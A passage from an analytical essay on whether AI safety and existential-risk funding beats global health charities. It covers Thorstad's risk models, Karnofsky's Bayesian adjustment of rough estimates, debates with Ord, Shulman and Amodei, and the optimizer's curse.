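| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

So the danger has to end soon, and the risk afterward has to be very low. Thorstad compares this to a person with a 20 percent chance of dying each day. It makes sense to spend heavily to survive if the danger lasts only a weekend, but if it lasts a year, the person will almost certainly die anyway and would do better to enjoy the time left.

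He looks at three reasons for expecting risk to fall and finds all three too weak. One is that humanity might become wiser, for example by uniting its governments. But several countries already contain at least 5 percent of the world's population, so a government that represented everyone would have at most 20 times as many people to protect as theirs do. He thinks this could make reducing risk at most 20 times as important to that government, far less than the change required.

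Richer societies may also spend more on safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner has an economic model in which this spending drives risk toward zero. Thorstad calls it one of the best arguments available, but objects that the danger in the model comes from consumption, while the risks that worry people most come from new technology. The model also assumes that society divides its resources optimally. And safety technology can itself be dangerous, since a system for deflecting asteroids from Earth could also send one toward it.

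Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts the existential risk from all natural causes over the next century at 1 in 10,000, compared with a total existential risk of 1 in 6. A hostile superintelligence that had conquered Earth would probably have little trouble conquering a colony on Mars.

### Period, cumulative and background risk

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) uses these ideas to criticize particular published estimates. He thinks they confuse two kinds of risk, leave out other dangers and exaggerate how many people will be born.

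Period risk is the chance of a catastrophe in one period, such as a century. Cumulative risk is the chance of at least one catastrophe over several periods. If the period risk is always r, the cumulative risk over N periods is 1 − (1 − r)ᴺ.

When Bostrom multiplies 10¹⁶ lives by 10⁻⁸, he treats the reduction as an extra 10⁻⁸ chance that humanity lives through all ten million centuries. To have even that small a chance when the risk is constant, humanity needs

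(1 − r)^10,000,000 = 10⁻⁸

This gives a risk of about 1.8 in a million per century (Thorstad's draft has 1.6). Many people who work on existential risk put it at 15 to 20 percent this century, roughly 100,000 times higher. A reduction that sounds tiny therefore requires an enormous change, which later generations would have to maintain. One generation at 10 percent risk lowers humanity's chance of survival about as much as 100,000 generations at one in a million each.

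The future would be huge even if humanity lasted less than a billion years. At a constant extinction risk of 1.8 in a million per century, humanity would survive for about 540,000 centuries on average. With Bostrom's population of a billion, that is about 5 × 10¹⁴ lives.

Background risk is the existential risk that a project does not affect. Thorstad shows why it matters with a 2017 estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie of the value of biosecurity (protection against engineered and natural pathogens). They assume that $250 billion would cut the risk of extinction from pathogens by 1 percent, and that if humanity avoided extinction, 10 billion people would live on Earth for a million years, for a total of 10¹⁶ years of life.

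One method puts the risk of extinction from pathogens at up to 1.4 in 10,000 per century. Cutting a risk of that size by 1 percent lowers the chance of extinction by 1.4 in a million, which saves an expected 14 billion years of life at about $18 each. This assumes that nothing else will destroy humanity during the million years the estimate covers.

If the total risk is instead 20 percent per century and the $250 billion affects only this century, the value is much easier to calculate. A century contains 10¹² years of life, so under the simple model, surviving it is worth 10¹² ÷ 0.2, or 5 × 10¹² years. Multiplying that by 1.4 in a million gives 7 million years of life, at about $36,000 each. The table shows the full range for this method.

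| Cost per year of life | Total risk 20% per century | Total risk 1% per century |
|---|---|---|
| Original estimate, no other risks | $18 to $50 | $18 to $50 |
| With background risk, project works in every century | $7,100 to $20,000 | $18 to $50 |
| With background risk, project works this century only | $35,000 to $100,000 | $1,800 to $5,000 |

Thorstad's benchmark for the best health charities is about $100 per year of life, so biosecurity is less cost-effective than they are in both columns of the last row. At a total risk of 1 percent, however, including background risk barely changes the estimate if the project keeps working in every century. The higher cost in that column comes almost entirely from assuming that the project works for only one century.

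Background risk matters so much here because pathogens account for less than a thousandth of the assumed 20 percent. If AI accounts for half, as some might think, cutting the risk from AI by 1 percent would cut the total by 0.5 percent, which is worth 50 million lives if a century contains 10 billion. At $250 billion, this would cost $5,000 per life, about the same as bed nets, so a cheaper way to achieve the same cut would be more cost-effective than nets.

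### How many people will be born?

Most of the large totals multiply the length of the future by the number of people that Earth, or the galaxy, could support. Thorstad objects that people don't have as many children as their planet can feed. Demographers expect the world's population to peak by 2100 at no more than 11 or 12 billion and then shrink. He cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman and only 20 to 30 billion more people are ever born, even without a catastrophe.

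Groups that have many children might eventually reverse the decline. Thorstad replies that fertility is falling quickly in those groups too, and that children don't reliably copy their parents' family size. But it is bold to predict that a trend will last for thousands of years, and even a small chance of a reversal could add far more expected lives than the projection includes.

Population also matters if humanity settles space. Thorstad takes a model by the philosopher Christian Tarsney in which people spread outward at a tenth of the speed of light. At that speed, a $1 million project to reduce extinction risk beats spending the money on global health if the later risk is below about 1.3 percent per century. When Thorstad assumes that settlers need a thousand years to fill a planet before moving on to the next star, five light-years away, the threshold falls to about 0.15 percent.

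Digital minds could make the future much larger still, since their designers could program them to multiply. But in Greaves and MacAskill's AI example, 25 billion lives at stake are enough to match bed nets. Even the gloomy projection has 20 to 30 billion births, and adding the people alive today takes the total past 25 billion.

### How likely does a safe future have to be?

The most effective reply to Thorstad is that the case for reducing existential risk requires only a chance that risk will fall. In *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* (2025), the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog gives a 10 percent chance that a state with almost no existential risk is possible, and another 10 percent chance that humanity, having escaped one catastrophe, would reach that state before something else destroyed it. Together these reduce the value of preventing the catastrophe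 by a factor of 100, which makes very little difference if the future could hold 10⁵² people.

Thorstad's own formulas support this reply. Suppose the risk is 20 percent per century for two centuries and one in a million per century after that. Cutting this century's risk by 10 percent, to 18 percent, is then worth about 16,000 centuries. Someone who gives this future a 1 percent chance, and otherwise expects the risk to stay at 20 percent forever, should value the cut at about 160 centuries. The simple model gives a tenth of a century. The expected value is the average of the values in the two futures, and the safe future contributes nearly all of it. Averaging the later risks first, to get 19.8 percent, and putting that into the simple model would be a mistake.

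The required credence depends on the cost of reducing risk and the size of the safe future. The table uses a cost of $10 billion per basis point of risk reduction, implied by Greaves and MacAskill's AI example, and $4,000 per life saved with bed nets. It excludes everyone outside the safe future.

| Lives in the safe future | Credence needed to match nets | Credence needed to be 1,000 times better |
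|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 4 |
| 10¹⁶ | 1 in 400,000 | 1 in 400 |
| 10²⁴ | 1 in 40 trillion | 1 in 40 billion |

This credence should be the chance that humanity reaches the safe future if the AI catastrophe doesn't happen, so it has to allow for everything else that could go wrong. If reducing the risk by one basis point costs $100 million, safety work saves more present lives per dollar, in expectation, than bed nets do, so its advantage over nets doesn't depend on reaching a safe future.

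A credence of 1 in 400 in a future of 10¹⁶ lives doesn't seem excessive, and advanced AI is the main reason to hold it. Bostrom's 2013 argument already assumed that risk would fall, although his short calculation doesn't include this. He thought the risk of ruin might be extremely low once humanity had safely developed nearly all possible technology, partly because superintelligent advisers could foresee dangers and plan against them. He also mentioned space colonies and that fewer dangerous technologies would be left to discover.

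In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad mentions the AI argument only in a footnote, setting it aside because it depends on questions about AI that are hard to settle in one paper. Elsewhere he answers that a rapid, permanent fall in risk by several orders of magnitude is a striking claim and that the usual arguments for it are inconclusive. This shows that nobody should take the time of perils for granted, but not that its probability is below 1 in 400, and neither of his papers gives a probability.

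Thorstad has another answer that doesn't depend on the time of perils. He argues that if earlier estimates overlooked three factors that each changed the result by orders of magnitude, current ones have probably overlooked others. An unknown factor could raise or lower the value, so this is a better reason to distrust the figures than to reduce them.

One reader of the post by Bentham's Bulldog objected that the argument now requires more assumptions. It used to assume that dangerous technology threatens a large future, and it now also assumes that the same technology, used well, will remove nearly every other threat. Someone who doubts that superintelligence is possible has no reason to accept this, and the reader thought many funders would find it unattractive. Another reader objected that in ordinary life, the more someone promises, the less likely they are to deliver, and saw no reason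 for astronomical promises to be different.

Bentham's Bulldog replies in advance to the second objection. The enormous values cancel out only if the probability of a large future falls at least as fast as its size grows, and even a small credence that it falls more slowly restores them. The arithmetic is correct, but it gives the most extravagant futures the most influence. The post then claims that the expected number of future people is infinite. Whether anyone should act on such small probabilities is a separate dispute.

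If safe AI would protect humanity from other dangers, how a grant prevents an AI catastrophe also matters. A technical method for making superintelligence safe would allow humanity to have that protection. A permanent ban on superintelligence might prevent the same catastrophe but leave humanity to face engineered pathogens and every later danger without that help. Grants for the method and the ban could reduce risk this century by the same number of basis points and save the same number of people alive today, yet differ enormously in how many future lives they would be expected to save.

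## Adjusting a rough estimate toward a prior

The estimates so far lead directly to a decision. If a calculation gives $125 per life, the donor compares that with the $5,000 it costs to save a life with malaria nets. In the 2011 post on GiveWell's blog, Karnofsky argued that the donor should first combine the calculation with a prior, which is what the donor believed about how much good a donation usually does before seeing the calculation. This Bayesian adjustment moves a rough estimate toward the prior, and moves it further when the estimate is less reliable.

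### Why an unbiased estimate is not enough

Karnofsky's simplest example is a choice between two restaurants on Yelp. A new one has three reviews averaging 5 stars, and an older one has 200 reviews averaging 4.75. He thought it fairly clear that the older one should rank higher.

The beer-ranking site BeerAdvocate handled this problem by averaging each beer's real reviews with ten imaginary ones at the site's average score, 3.66 out of 5. By that method, the new restaurant would score 3.97 and the older one 4.70. The older restaurant would rank higher even with a single imaginary review, but the number of imaginary reviews matters more when the candidates are more closely matched. Karnofsky believed that BeerAdvocate had once used a larger number, and that little-known beers overtook mainstream ones when the site reduced it.

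His argument about charities has four premises:

1. An estimate of a charity's value is the true value plus an error.
2. The donor has other information about how much good such actions do.
3. The larger the likely error, the less the estimate should change the donor's mind.
4. For many charities, the likely error is larger than the real differences between charities.

A very high but rough estimate should therefore change the donor's mind only a little. This is true even if the estimate is unbiased, meaning as likely to be too low as too high, as people who take such estimates literally often argue it is. An unbiased method only guarantees that errors average out for a given true value, whereas the donor knows the estimate and wants to find the true value.

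Ord, who co-founded the donors' group Giving What We Can, illustrated this in a comment on the post. If someone scores 150 on an IQ test, we should expect a lower score on a second test, because the average is 100 and scores near 150 are rare. If people's true scores have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 15 points and the test's error has a standard deviation of 5, the best guess of this person's true score is 145. The test is fair, but a score of 150 comes more often from a lucky person with a true score of 140 than from an unlucky person with a true score of 160.

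This applies even to a single estimate that nobody picked for being high. Choosing the highest of many estimates adds to the problem.

### The formula

Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, worked out the mathematics for Karnofsky. Suppose the prior is a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean m and standard deviation s. The estimate is e, and its error is also normal, with standard deviation t. The adjusted value is

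(m/s² + e/t²) ÷ (1/s² + 1/t²)

The adjusted estimate is an average of the prior mean and the original estimate, each weighted by the inverse of its variance (the standard deviation squared). If the prior has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the formula simplifies to e ÷ (1 + t²), where e is the original estimate and t is the standard deviation of its error. An estimate of 10 then has the following adjusted values.

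| Standard deviation of the error | Adjusted value |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.9 |
| 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.1 |

One reader objected to the second case when Karnofsky posted GiveWell's argument on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI. The reader argued that the prior and the estimate barely overlap, so they can't both be right, and a sensible person should notice the confusion instead of settling on 5. The numbers support this. If the prior and the error both have a standard deviation of 1, an estimate of 10 or more should turn up less than once in a trillion times, so seeing one is good reason to think that the prior or the assumed error is wrong. The objection doesn't affect the last row, where the error is so large that an estimate of 10 is unsurprising.

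Karnofsky thought most charity estimates were like the last row. For a back-of-the-envelope claim of X, he assumed an error of X as well, so that the right answer could easily be 0 or 2X. The adjusted value is then

X ÷ (X² + 1)

After adjustment, a claim of 1 becomes 0.5, a claim of 10 becomes 0.1, and a claim of 1,000 becomes 0.001. Beyond a certain point, larger claims produce smaller adjusted estimates. In the comments on GiveWell's follow-up post, Karnofsky defended this by saying that he already reacts this way. If he had calculated that nets save a life for $0.0001, he said, he would have suspected a mistake.

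Ord doubted that the error grows as fast as the claim and suggested an error of X/2 or the square root of X for a claim of X. Karnofsky answered that X/2 leads to the same conclusion, and it does, since a claim of 10 becomes 0.38 and a claim of 1,000 becomes 0.004. The square root leads to a different one, because the adjusted value is then X ÷ (X + 1), which rises toward 1 as X grows. An enormous claim still counts for very little, but it counts for more than a smaller one.

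### Why a 99 percent discount can be too small

People who sense that an estimate is too optimistic often multiply it by 10 percent or 1 percent. Karnofsky objected that they choose these percentages without considering how rough the estimate is, how far it lies from the prior, or how strong the prior is.

In his model, a 99 percent discount is about right for a claim of 10, which it reduces to 0.1. The same discount reduces a claim of 1,000 to 10, which is 10,000 times what the formula gives. It reduces a claim of a million to 10,000, when the formula gives a millionth. Any fixed percentage discount is too small for a large enough claim, and someone can always make the claim larger.

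He found the same mistake in a paper by Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg about arguments that may be flawed. A safety report might argue that an experiment has only a tiny chance of causing a disaster, but the argument could contain an error. The chance of disaster is therefore

(chance the argument is sound × risk if it is sound) + (chance it is flawed × risk if it is flawed)

Suppose a report puts the risk of a disaster at one in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 risk of disaster in that case, the total risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. Ord and his coauthors added that their reasoning would make a large difference even if it had a 90 percent chance of being wrong. In this example, the risk would still be about 100 times the reported figure.

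Karnofsky thought the 90 percent made an aggressive claim look cautious. Ord answered that the paper's method is consistent with Bayesian probability but that a normal or lognormal prior would be wrong in such cases. The equation is a rule of probability, so nobody can reject it. A fixed discount is a mistake only if larger claims are more likely to be wrong, and by enough to offset their size. Whether this is true depends on the shape of the prior.

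### What a normal prior rules out

A normal distribution makes values far above the mean practically impossible. Carl Shulman pointed out that it gives a charity less than a 1 in 100 billion chance of being seven standard deviations above the median. Yet vaccination in poor countries appears to save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical lifesaving spending in rich ones. Someone with a normal prior could never believe this, because a hoax or a systematic error would always seem more likely to them. They would also have to deny, even in hindsight, that smallpox vaccination and the Green Revolution in farming did vastly more good than typical projects.

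Shulman also derived what he called a "Charity Doomsday Argument." Astronomers found 90 percent of the largest dangerous asteroids for a few million dollars a year over a couple of decades. If humanity has a long and populous future, that money did an astronomical amount of good. Under the prior, no charity can do that much good. A donor who accepts the prior must therefore conclude, without looking at any evidence about the future, that humanity is heading for extinction, stagnation or a cramped future. Shulman found this implausible.

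Karnofsky agreed that nobody should literally use a normal prior for lives saved. He had chosen it to simplify the mathematics, and he thought a lognormal prior was defensible. He expected his main conclusions to hold for most power laws too, though he said he hadn't proved it. Ord's rough prior mixed normal, lognormal and power-law distributions. Ord rejected a pure lognormal because it leaves no room for projects that do harm and because its upper tail is still too thin to fit smallpox eradication and the Green Revolution.

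### Lognormal and power-law priors

A quantity is lognormal if its logarithm is normally distributed, so its values vary by factors instead of by fixed amounts. Suppose the prior for a project's value is lognormal, with a median of 1 and a standard deviation of one order of magnitude (a factor of ten). Someone claims that a project is worth a million, which is six orders of magnitude above the median, and the claim's error has a standard deviation of three orders.

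Applied to the logarithms, Amodei's formula gives 6 ÷ (1 + 3²) = 0.6 orders of magnitude, so the adjusted median is 10^0.6, or about 4. The remaining variance of the logarithm is 1 ÷ (1 + 1/9) = 0.9.

However, the donor needs the mean, which is higher than the median because a lognormal distribution has a long upper tail. If the variance is V, measured in squared orders of magnitude, the mean is 10^(1.15V) times the median. For a variance of 0.9, this is a factor of about 11, so the adjusted mean is about 43. The prior's mean was 14, so a claim of a million only triples the expected value.

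Guy Srinivasan, a reader, noticed that the original analysis mixed up the mean and the median of the error. The calculation above assumes that the estimate is as likely to be too high as too low. If its errors instead average to zero in lives saved, the adjusted mean is about 470. Srinivasan recalculated some cases on that assumption and found that Karnofsky's general point still held, as it does here.

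Extreme values are much more common under a power law. With an exponent of 1, one project in ten is worth at least 10, and one in a million is worth at least a million. On a logarithmic scale, this prior falls at the same proportional rate everywhere. Multiplying a bell curve by it shifts the curve toward lower values without changing its shape, and the size of the shift doesn't depend on where the curve started.

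For an error of t orders of magnitude, the curve moves down by 2.3t² orders. Its mean is still 1.15t² orders above its median, so the mean ends up 1.15t² orders below the claim. With an error of one order, the claim is divided by 10^1.15, or about 14, so a claim of a million becomes about 71,000. A claim a billion times larger is divided by the same amount, so astronomical claims are still astronomical after the adjustment.

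The table compares the adjusted means under the two priors. The power law starts at a minimum value of 1.

| Claim | Error, in orders of magnitude | Lognormal prior | Power-law prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 1 | 3,800 | 71,000 |
| 10⁶ | 3 | 43 | 92 |
| 10¹⁶ | 1 | 380 million | 7 × 10¹⁴ |
| 10¹⁶ | 3 | 430 | 7.5 million |

The size of the error matters much more than the shape of the prior for a claim of a million, but both matter a great deal for a claim of 10¹⁶.

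A lognormal prior also leads to a milder version of Shulman's doomsday argument. In Greaves and MacAskill's AI example, a future of 10²⁴ lives makes safety spending about 4 × 10¹³ times as good as bed nets. If bed nets are the median project and the standard deviation is one order of magnitude, the prior chance of finding a project that good is about 1 in 10⁴². A donor with this prior must be almost certain that the future will be smaller, that money can't affect it, or that ordinary charity affects it too, and nobody has evidence to justify that much certainty.

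### Could a worthless project get the same estimate?

The power-law result assumes that an estimate is usually within a certain factor of the true value, even when that value is small. Under this assumption, with an error of three orders of magnitude, a project worth 1 would get an estimate of 10¹⁶ or more about one time in 20 million. AI safety estimates don't satisfy the assumption, because anyone can get 10¹⁶ for a worthless project by multiplying a guess about its effect by the size of the future.

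Several LessWrong readers preferred an either-or model because an asteroid program, for example, will probably either do nothing or save the world. Karnofsky replied that his prior was about the expected value of an action, and that the probability of catastrophe is itself a wild guess, so the estimate can be wrong by any amount. That is a fair defense of a continuous distribution, but the either-or model makes the disagreement easier to see.

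Suppose a project is worth either X or nothing. Let p be the prior chance that it is worth X, and suppose projects that work are k times as likely to get an estimate of X as projects that don't. If p is small, the expected value after seeing the estimate is approximately

X × p × k

If p is 1 in X, the expected value is k however large the claim is. Larger claims are worth less if p falls faster than X rises, and more if it falls more slowly. In a comment on the follow-up post, Karnofsky proposed almost the same test: whether the chance of an impact of at least X falls faster than X rises. He thought any prior failing this test would have strange implications.

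For AI safety, though, X is the amount of risk removed multiplied by the number of lives at stake, and the test gives different results for the two. Shulman's objection is sound for the number of lives, which depends on the future, not on the project. Going from the 8 billion people alive today to 10¹⁶ lives multiplies the value by about a million. Giving the larger future a 1 in 400 chance lowers the probability by only a factor of 400, so the larger future still adds more to the expected value.

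The amount of risk removed does depend on the project, and here Karnofsky's skepticism seems right. A claim that a grant removes 100 basis points of risk deserves much more doubt than a claim that it removes 0.01 basis points. It makes sense to adjust the estimated risk reduction toward what grants usually achieve and to assign a separate credence to the size of the future, because a single prior for the final number hides which part the donor doubts.

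### The goal and the method

Ord also complained that Karnofsky had confused the goal of maximizing expected value with the method of calculating it. He thought few people would dispute the goal in this kind of decision, and that Karnofsky was really objecting to the use of unadjusted figures. Ord said that Giving What We Can had been adjusting its estimates informally since before its launch in 2009, and that it published unadjusted figures because it had no others.

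Karnofsky agreed that he was not attacking the goal, but he doubted that Giving What We Can accepted the rest of his argument. It had described some charities that treat parasitic worms and similar diseases as about 100 times as effective as typical health programs in poor countries. Its co-founder Will Crouch, now William MacAskill, had argued in 2010 that one deworming charity was worth recommending even if a quarter of its budget did nothing. He divided a published estimate of $3.40 per year of healthy life by 74 percent and got $4.60, which was still excellent. That calculation adjusts for wasted money but not for the chance that the $3.40 estimate is wrong.

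Crouch had also written that uncertainty counts against a program only if the uncertainty is lopsided or the donor dislikes risk. The IQ example shows that this is mistaken. A symmetrical error still lowers the expected value of an unusually high estimate, even for a donor who doesn't mind risk.

Amodei then suggested a third interpretation of Karnofsky's view: expected value may be the right goal in principle, but explicit calculations are often the wrong way to pursue it because they are too hard to do well. Everything in World War II followed from the motion of particles, but nobody could explain the war by simulating them. Similarly, it is easier to see that the rule of law is good for a country than to calculate how many lives it saves. Amodei intended his formula to show that raw estimates mislead people, and he doubted that anyone could reliably use it to produce better ones.

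Karnofsky mostly agreed. He was open to formal adjustments, but he had never seen one in the cost-effectiveness estimates he had examined, and he thought writing down a prior usually loses information. He admitted that relying on gut feeling can be an excuse for believing what one wants.

Jonah Sinick, another participant, replied that charities may differ in value by many orders of magnitude and that intuition often fails to notice such differences. The philosopher Nick Beckstead thought the best available calculation should be "by far the most important input" into a large philanthropic decision, after a check that the result makes sense. Their point applies especially to AI safety, because few people have any intuition about the difference between a tenth of a basis point and ten basis points, yet that difference can determine whether a grant is better than bed nets.

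Amodei preferred to ask whether anyone understood a danger well enough to act on it. If so, he expected a calculation to favor acting, and if not, he thought a detailed model would probably be wrong. In 2011 the existential risks he took seriously were mainly asteroids and nuclear war. His test is reasonable, but its answer can change quickly, and a funder can't use it to choose between two safety programs.

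### What prior fits AI safety work?

BeerAdvocate can calculate the average score of all its beers, but nobody has an equivalent figure for charities, and it isn't obvious which charities to average. Karnofsky asked whether the prior for a deworming charity should come from deworming charities, health charities, all charities or all altruistic spending.

The width of the prior is just as uncertain. David Barry, a reader, started with a charity that supposedly saves a life for $100 and assumed this put it in the top 5 percent. If the middle 95 percent of charities span four orders of magnitude in cost-effectiveness, the median charity saves a life for about $4,500. If they span only one, the median is about $260. Some people respond to this uncertainty by saying they have no real prior and taking the estimate as it stands. Karnofsky rejected this because everyone has at least seen the results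 of their own past actions.

For existential risk, Karnofsky used all giving opportunities as one reference class. His impression was that rough calculations would have shown enormous value for many past projects and that few had delivered it, but he had not counted them. Beckstead thought a prior of this kind suited health charities in poor countries, where there is some information about how their effects are distributed, but he saw no reason to be shocked if some project had a very small effect on existential risk.

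The prior could also come from other reference classes. Asteroid tracking is an existential risk project that worked, but astronomers knew what they were looking for, and choosing a famous success makes the prior too optimistic. Research on the safety of technologies that don't exist yet would be a closer match to work on AI risk, but using that class fairly would mean counting the projects that led nowhere as well as the ones people remember.

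None of these reference classes can provide a prior for the reduction in existential risk itself, but they can provide priors for earlier steps in the chain. Funders can check how often research programs produce something useful, how often companies adopt outside safety work, and how often trainees stay in a field. An estimate that assumes much better results than usual at one of these steps needs a specific reason.

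The choice of class can decide the comparison with nets even when only present lives count. At $100 million per basis point, for example, safety work is 40 times as cost-effective as nets. This example assumes an error of two orders of magnitude and a lognormal prior with a standard deviation of one order. The size of the error is a judgment, but a reasonable one, since the estimates compared earlier ranged from $5.5 million to $22 billion per basis point and one contained a 33-fold mistake.

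| Median project in the reference class | Adjusted median | Adjusted mean |
|---|---|---|
| A hundredth as good as nets | 0.05 times nets | 0.4 times nets |
| A tenth as good as nets | 0.3 times nets | 2.8 times nets |
| As good as nets | 2.1 times nets | 17 times nets |

Judged by the mean, safety work beats nets if the median project in the class is at least 1/36 as good as nets. In the last row, most of the 17 comes from the prior, which has a mean of 14. A donor who finds that too optimistic should choose a narrower prior, since the high mean comes from assuming that some projects are hundreds of times better than the median.

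Adjusting an estimate can also count the same doubts twice. A LessWrong reader pointed out that people have often already adjusted the numbers they publish toward their own priors. In the formula's second case, an estimate of 10 becomes 5. If an author has already made that adjustment and reports 5, a donor who adjusts it again gets 2.5. Sempere set the upper limit on the AI safety community's achievement at 2 percentage points because more seemed unreasonable to him, and the student with the career spreadsheet deliberately chose skeptical inputs. A donor should adjust such figures only for doubts their authors haven't already accounted for.

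More evidence reduces the adjustment. An estimate of 10 with an error of 10 becomes only 0.1 after adjustment. Ten independent estimates of 10 have a combined error of about 3.2, which raises the result to 0.9, and a hundred raise it to 5. Karnofsky therefore gave much more weight to conclusions that several unrelated lines of analysis support. The figures near $100 million per basis point are not independent. If they all share the same mistaken guess about what research can achieve, averaging a hundred of them does not reduce that error.

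## Why the highest estimate is usually too high

A rough estimate needs adjusting even if it is the only one a donor looks at. But donors usually compare many projects and fund the one that looks best, which creates a further problem. A project may have the highest estimate because it is the best, or because someone made a large mistake in its favor.

If someone picks the option with the highest estimate, that estimate will on average exceed the option's true value, even when every estimate is unbiased. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006. It is similar to the winner's curse in auctions, where the lowest bidder for a building contract has often underestimated the cost and then loses money on the job.

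The statistician Andrew Gelman and two colleagues published independent work on the same problem a year later. In *The optimizer's curse* (2026), Gelman points out that the option with the highest estimate may still be the best bet, and that the mistake is to believe the estimate itself.

### How far off the winner is

In Smith and Winkler's simplest example, every option has a true value of zero, and each estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reprints their results for up to ten options and gives a formula that covers a hundred. In the last column below, the standard deviation is one order of magnitude, so a typical error is a factor of ten.

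| Equally good options | Average overestimate of the winner, in standard deviations | Typical overestimate if errors are tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | None |
| 2 | 0.56 | 4 times |
| 3 | 0.85 | 7 times |
| 10 | 1.54 | 35 times |
| 100 | 2.5 | 320 times |

Suppose a donor compares cost estimates for ten equally good safety grants, each typically off by a factor of ten, and the lowest is $100 million per basis point of existential risk reduced. That grant's true cost is probably nearer $3.5 billion per basis point, which is barely better than malaria nets for someone who counts only present lives. If its estimate was the lowest of a hundred, the true cost is more like $32 billion.

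The curse can't make the winning estimate too low on average. The winner has the highest estimate, so its estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's, while its true value is no higher. Its error, meaning its estimate minus its true value, is therefore at least as large as the best option's error. The best option's error averages zero because the estimates are unbiased, so the winner's error must average zero or more.

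The overestimate is largest when the options are equally good. If one option is far better than the rest, it will usually have the highest estimate because of its true value rather than its error. Smith and Winkler simulated three options whose true values are evenly spaced, again with errors of one unit. Their correction to the paper (Smith and Winkler 2007) replaced some of the results after a consultant noticed a mistake in the simulation.

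| Gap between neighboring options | Overestimate, as first printed | Overestimate, corrected | Chance of picking the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

The curse is harder to escape than they had suggested. Even when the gap between options is as large as a typical error, the highest estimate is still too high by more than half a standard deviation.

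### Comparing shaky estimates with solid ones

The optimizer's curse is worse when some estimates are much rougher than others. Suppose a donor has estimates for ten health programs and ten AI safety projects, and all twenty are actually as good as malaria nets. The health estimates are typically off by a factor of 1.6 and the safety estimates by a factor of ten, with independent errors. The highest-rated health program will appear about twice as good as nets, and the highest-rated safety project about 35 times as good. A safety project will rank first about 99 percent of the time.

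That mistake does no harm, because the projects are equally good. But if the safety projects are really only a tenth as good as nets, the donor will still choose one of them about 63 percent of the time, and will then do a tenth as much good as any of the health programs would have.

However, the errors in AI safety estimates aren't independent, because many of the estimates share a guess about the chance of catastrophe or about what research can achieve. In a simple case from Smith and Winkler, two options are equally good, and each has an estimate that is equally likely to be too high or too low by the same amount. If the errors are independent, there is a 75 percent chance that at least one estimate is too high, and the donor will pick an option whose estimate is too high. If the errors are always the same, the chance is only 50 percent, and choosing between the options adds no bias.

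In the example with twenty equally good projects, suppose all ten safety estimates share a single tenfold error. The winner's typical overestimate then falls from a factor of 35 to about 4. Evaluating more safety projects no longer increases the overestimate, but a badly wrong shared guess distorts every comparison between safety work and nets.

### When the ranking changes

If every estimate is equally rough and the donor has the same prior for every project, adjusting the estimates doesn't change their ranking. The donor should fund the same project but expect less from it. The lower estimate matters to a donor who is deciding whether to fund any safety project at all or save the money for later.

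The ranking of projects can change if some estimates are rougher than others. Suppose projects' true values vary around an average of 0 with a standard deviation of 1. A health program has an estimate of 2 with a standard error of 0.5, and a safety project has an estimate of 4 with a standard error of 2. Adjusting both toward the average gives 1.6 for the health program and 0.8 for the safety project, so the health program is the better choice.

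But this assumes that safety projects differ from one another no more than health programs do. If the true values of safety projects have a standard deviation of 4, the safety project's adjusted value is 3.2 and it ranks first again. A defender of AI safety can reasonably argue that safety projects differ more, since a few might help prevent a catastrophe and many will achieve nothing. So the roughness of the safety estimates isn't enough reason to prefer health charities, because the donor also needs to know how much the projects really differ.

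### Christian Smith's objection

Smith and Winkler recommend making the Bayesian adjustment described earlier and then ranking the adjusted estimates. If the prior is right, this removes the curse no matter how many options there are. Luke Muehlhauser, a former executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called the solution "rather straightforward" in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

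Christian Smith, who had been an analyst at GiveWell for about two and a half years and led work on its main cost-effectiveness models, disagreed. In *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019), he accepted that the remedy may work very well for an organization with plenty of records of both its estimates and the measured results. Donors rarely have such records, because few charities have measured their impact rigorously and many causes are new.

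Smith called the remedy a "wrong-way reduction", the writer David Chapman's term for replacing a hard problem with an apparently simple solution that turns out to be more troublesome. The donor doesn't know how good projects are, and the remedy starts with an estimate of how good projects usually are. People then guess. Smith described putting the chance that someone develops whole-brain emulation (running a copy of a brain on a computer) in his lifetime at 1 in 10,000, then at 1 in 100, and settling on 1 in 1,000 as a compromise.

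Karnofsky preferred to rely on intuition instead of writing down a prior. Christian Smith thought this was sensible but objected to calling it a Bayesian adjustment, since anyone who can describe a prior can put it into the formula.

Smith and Winkler proved that a donor who uses the remedy should expect no disappointment on average. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions*, a reader pointed out that this expectation is based on the donor's own beliefs. The proof works for any prior, including a terrible one, so the remedy doesn't guarantee that the donor will avoid disappointment in practice.

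The reader illustrated this with coins. In one version, a person has 10,000 coins and knows that one of them lands heads 60 percent of the time. The others are fair, but the person doesn't know this and considers every possible bias equally likely. If the person flips each coin ten times, at least one fair coin will almost certainly land heads every time. The adjusted estimate of that coin's chance of landing heads is 11/12, or about 92 percent, so the person chooses it over the biased coin and gets heads half the time.

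A defender of the remedy replied that this person had a bad prior and should use a better one. That is easy with coins. The person's prior implies that about 900 of the 10,000 coins will land heads ten times in a row, but only about 10 will, so anyone who counts them will see that the prior is wrong. Smith and Winkler, and Gelman's group, used models that can learn about the prior from the whole set of options in this way. But coin flips are results, and a funder with 10,000 estimates of existential risk reduction has no results to compare them with.

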